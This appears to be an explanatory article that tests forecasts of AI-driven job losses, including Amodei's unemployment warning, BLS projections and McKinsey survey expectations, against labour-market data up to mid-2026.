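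Nineteen months after Amodei's warning, the early end of his predicted time range has passed without the job losses he forecast. Unemployment has not approached 10%, and far fewer than half of entry-level office jobs have disappeared. Fewer than half as many employers reported that AI had cut their headcount by mid-2026 as had predicted it would.

Unemployment could still reach 10% by May 2030, the late end of Amodei's range. About 10 million more Americans would have to be out of work, and the unemployment rate would have to rise by 0.15 percentage points a month. It rose faster in the last financial crisis, from 5% to 10% in 22 months. But a collapse in demand across the economy caused that rise, and so far AI has not caused even a small one.

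The part of the forecast about entry-level jobs has more support. Young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind other groups, mainly since AI became widespread. But if the 19% gap keeps widening by four points every eleven months, it will reach about 36% in May 2030, well short of the half that Amodei forecast, even on the generous assumption that AI causes all of it. For Amodei to be right, the effect would have to speed up considerably. That could happen if companies start giving agents whole jobs instead of single tasks.

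The Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of total employment is on track. It predicted growth of 3.1% over ten years, or about 43,000 new jobs a month, and the average for 2026 is 71,000. Its forecasts for particular occupations look less reliable. It expected the number of American customer service representatives to fall by about 5% by 2034, but call centres worldwide have already lost that share of their jobs in under three years.

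Ramírez and colleagues estimate that 11 million Americans may need a new occupation. This will be hard to confirm or refute, because millions of people change occupation in any decade and few could say whether they needed to.

The next forecast that can be checked comes from McKinsey's latest survey, in which 39% of respondents expect AI to reduce headcount within a year, 43% expect little or no change and 10% expect an increase. If their forecast is as inaccurate as last year's, about 17% will report cuts in mid-2027.
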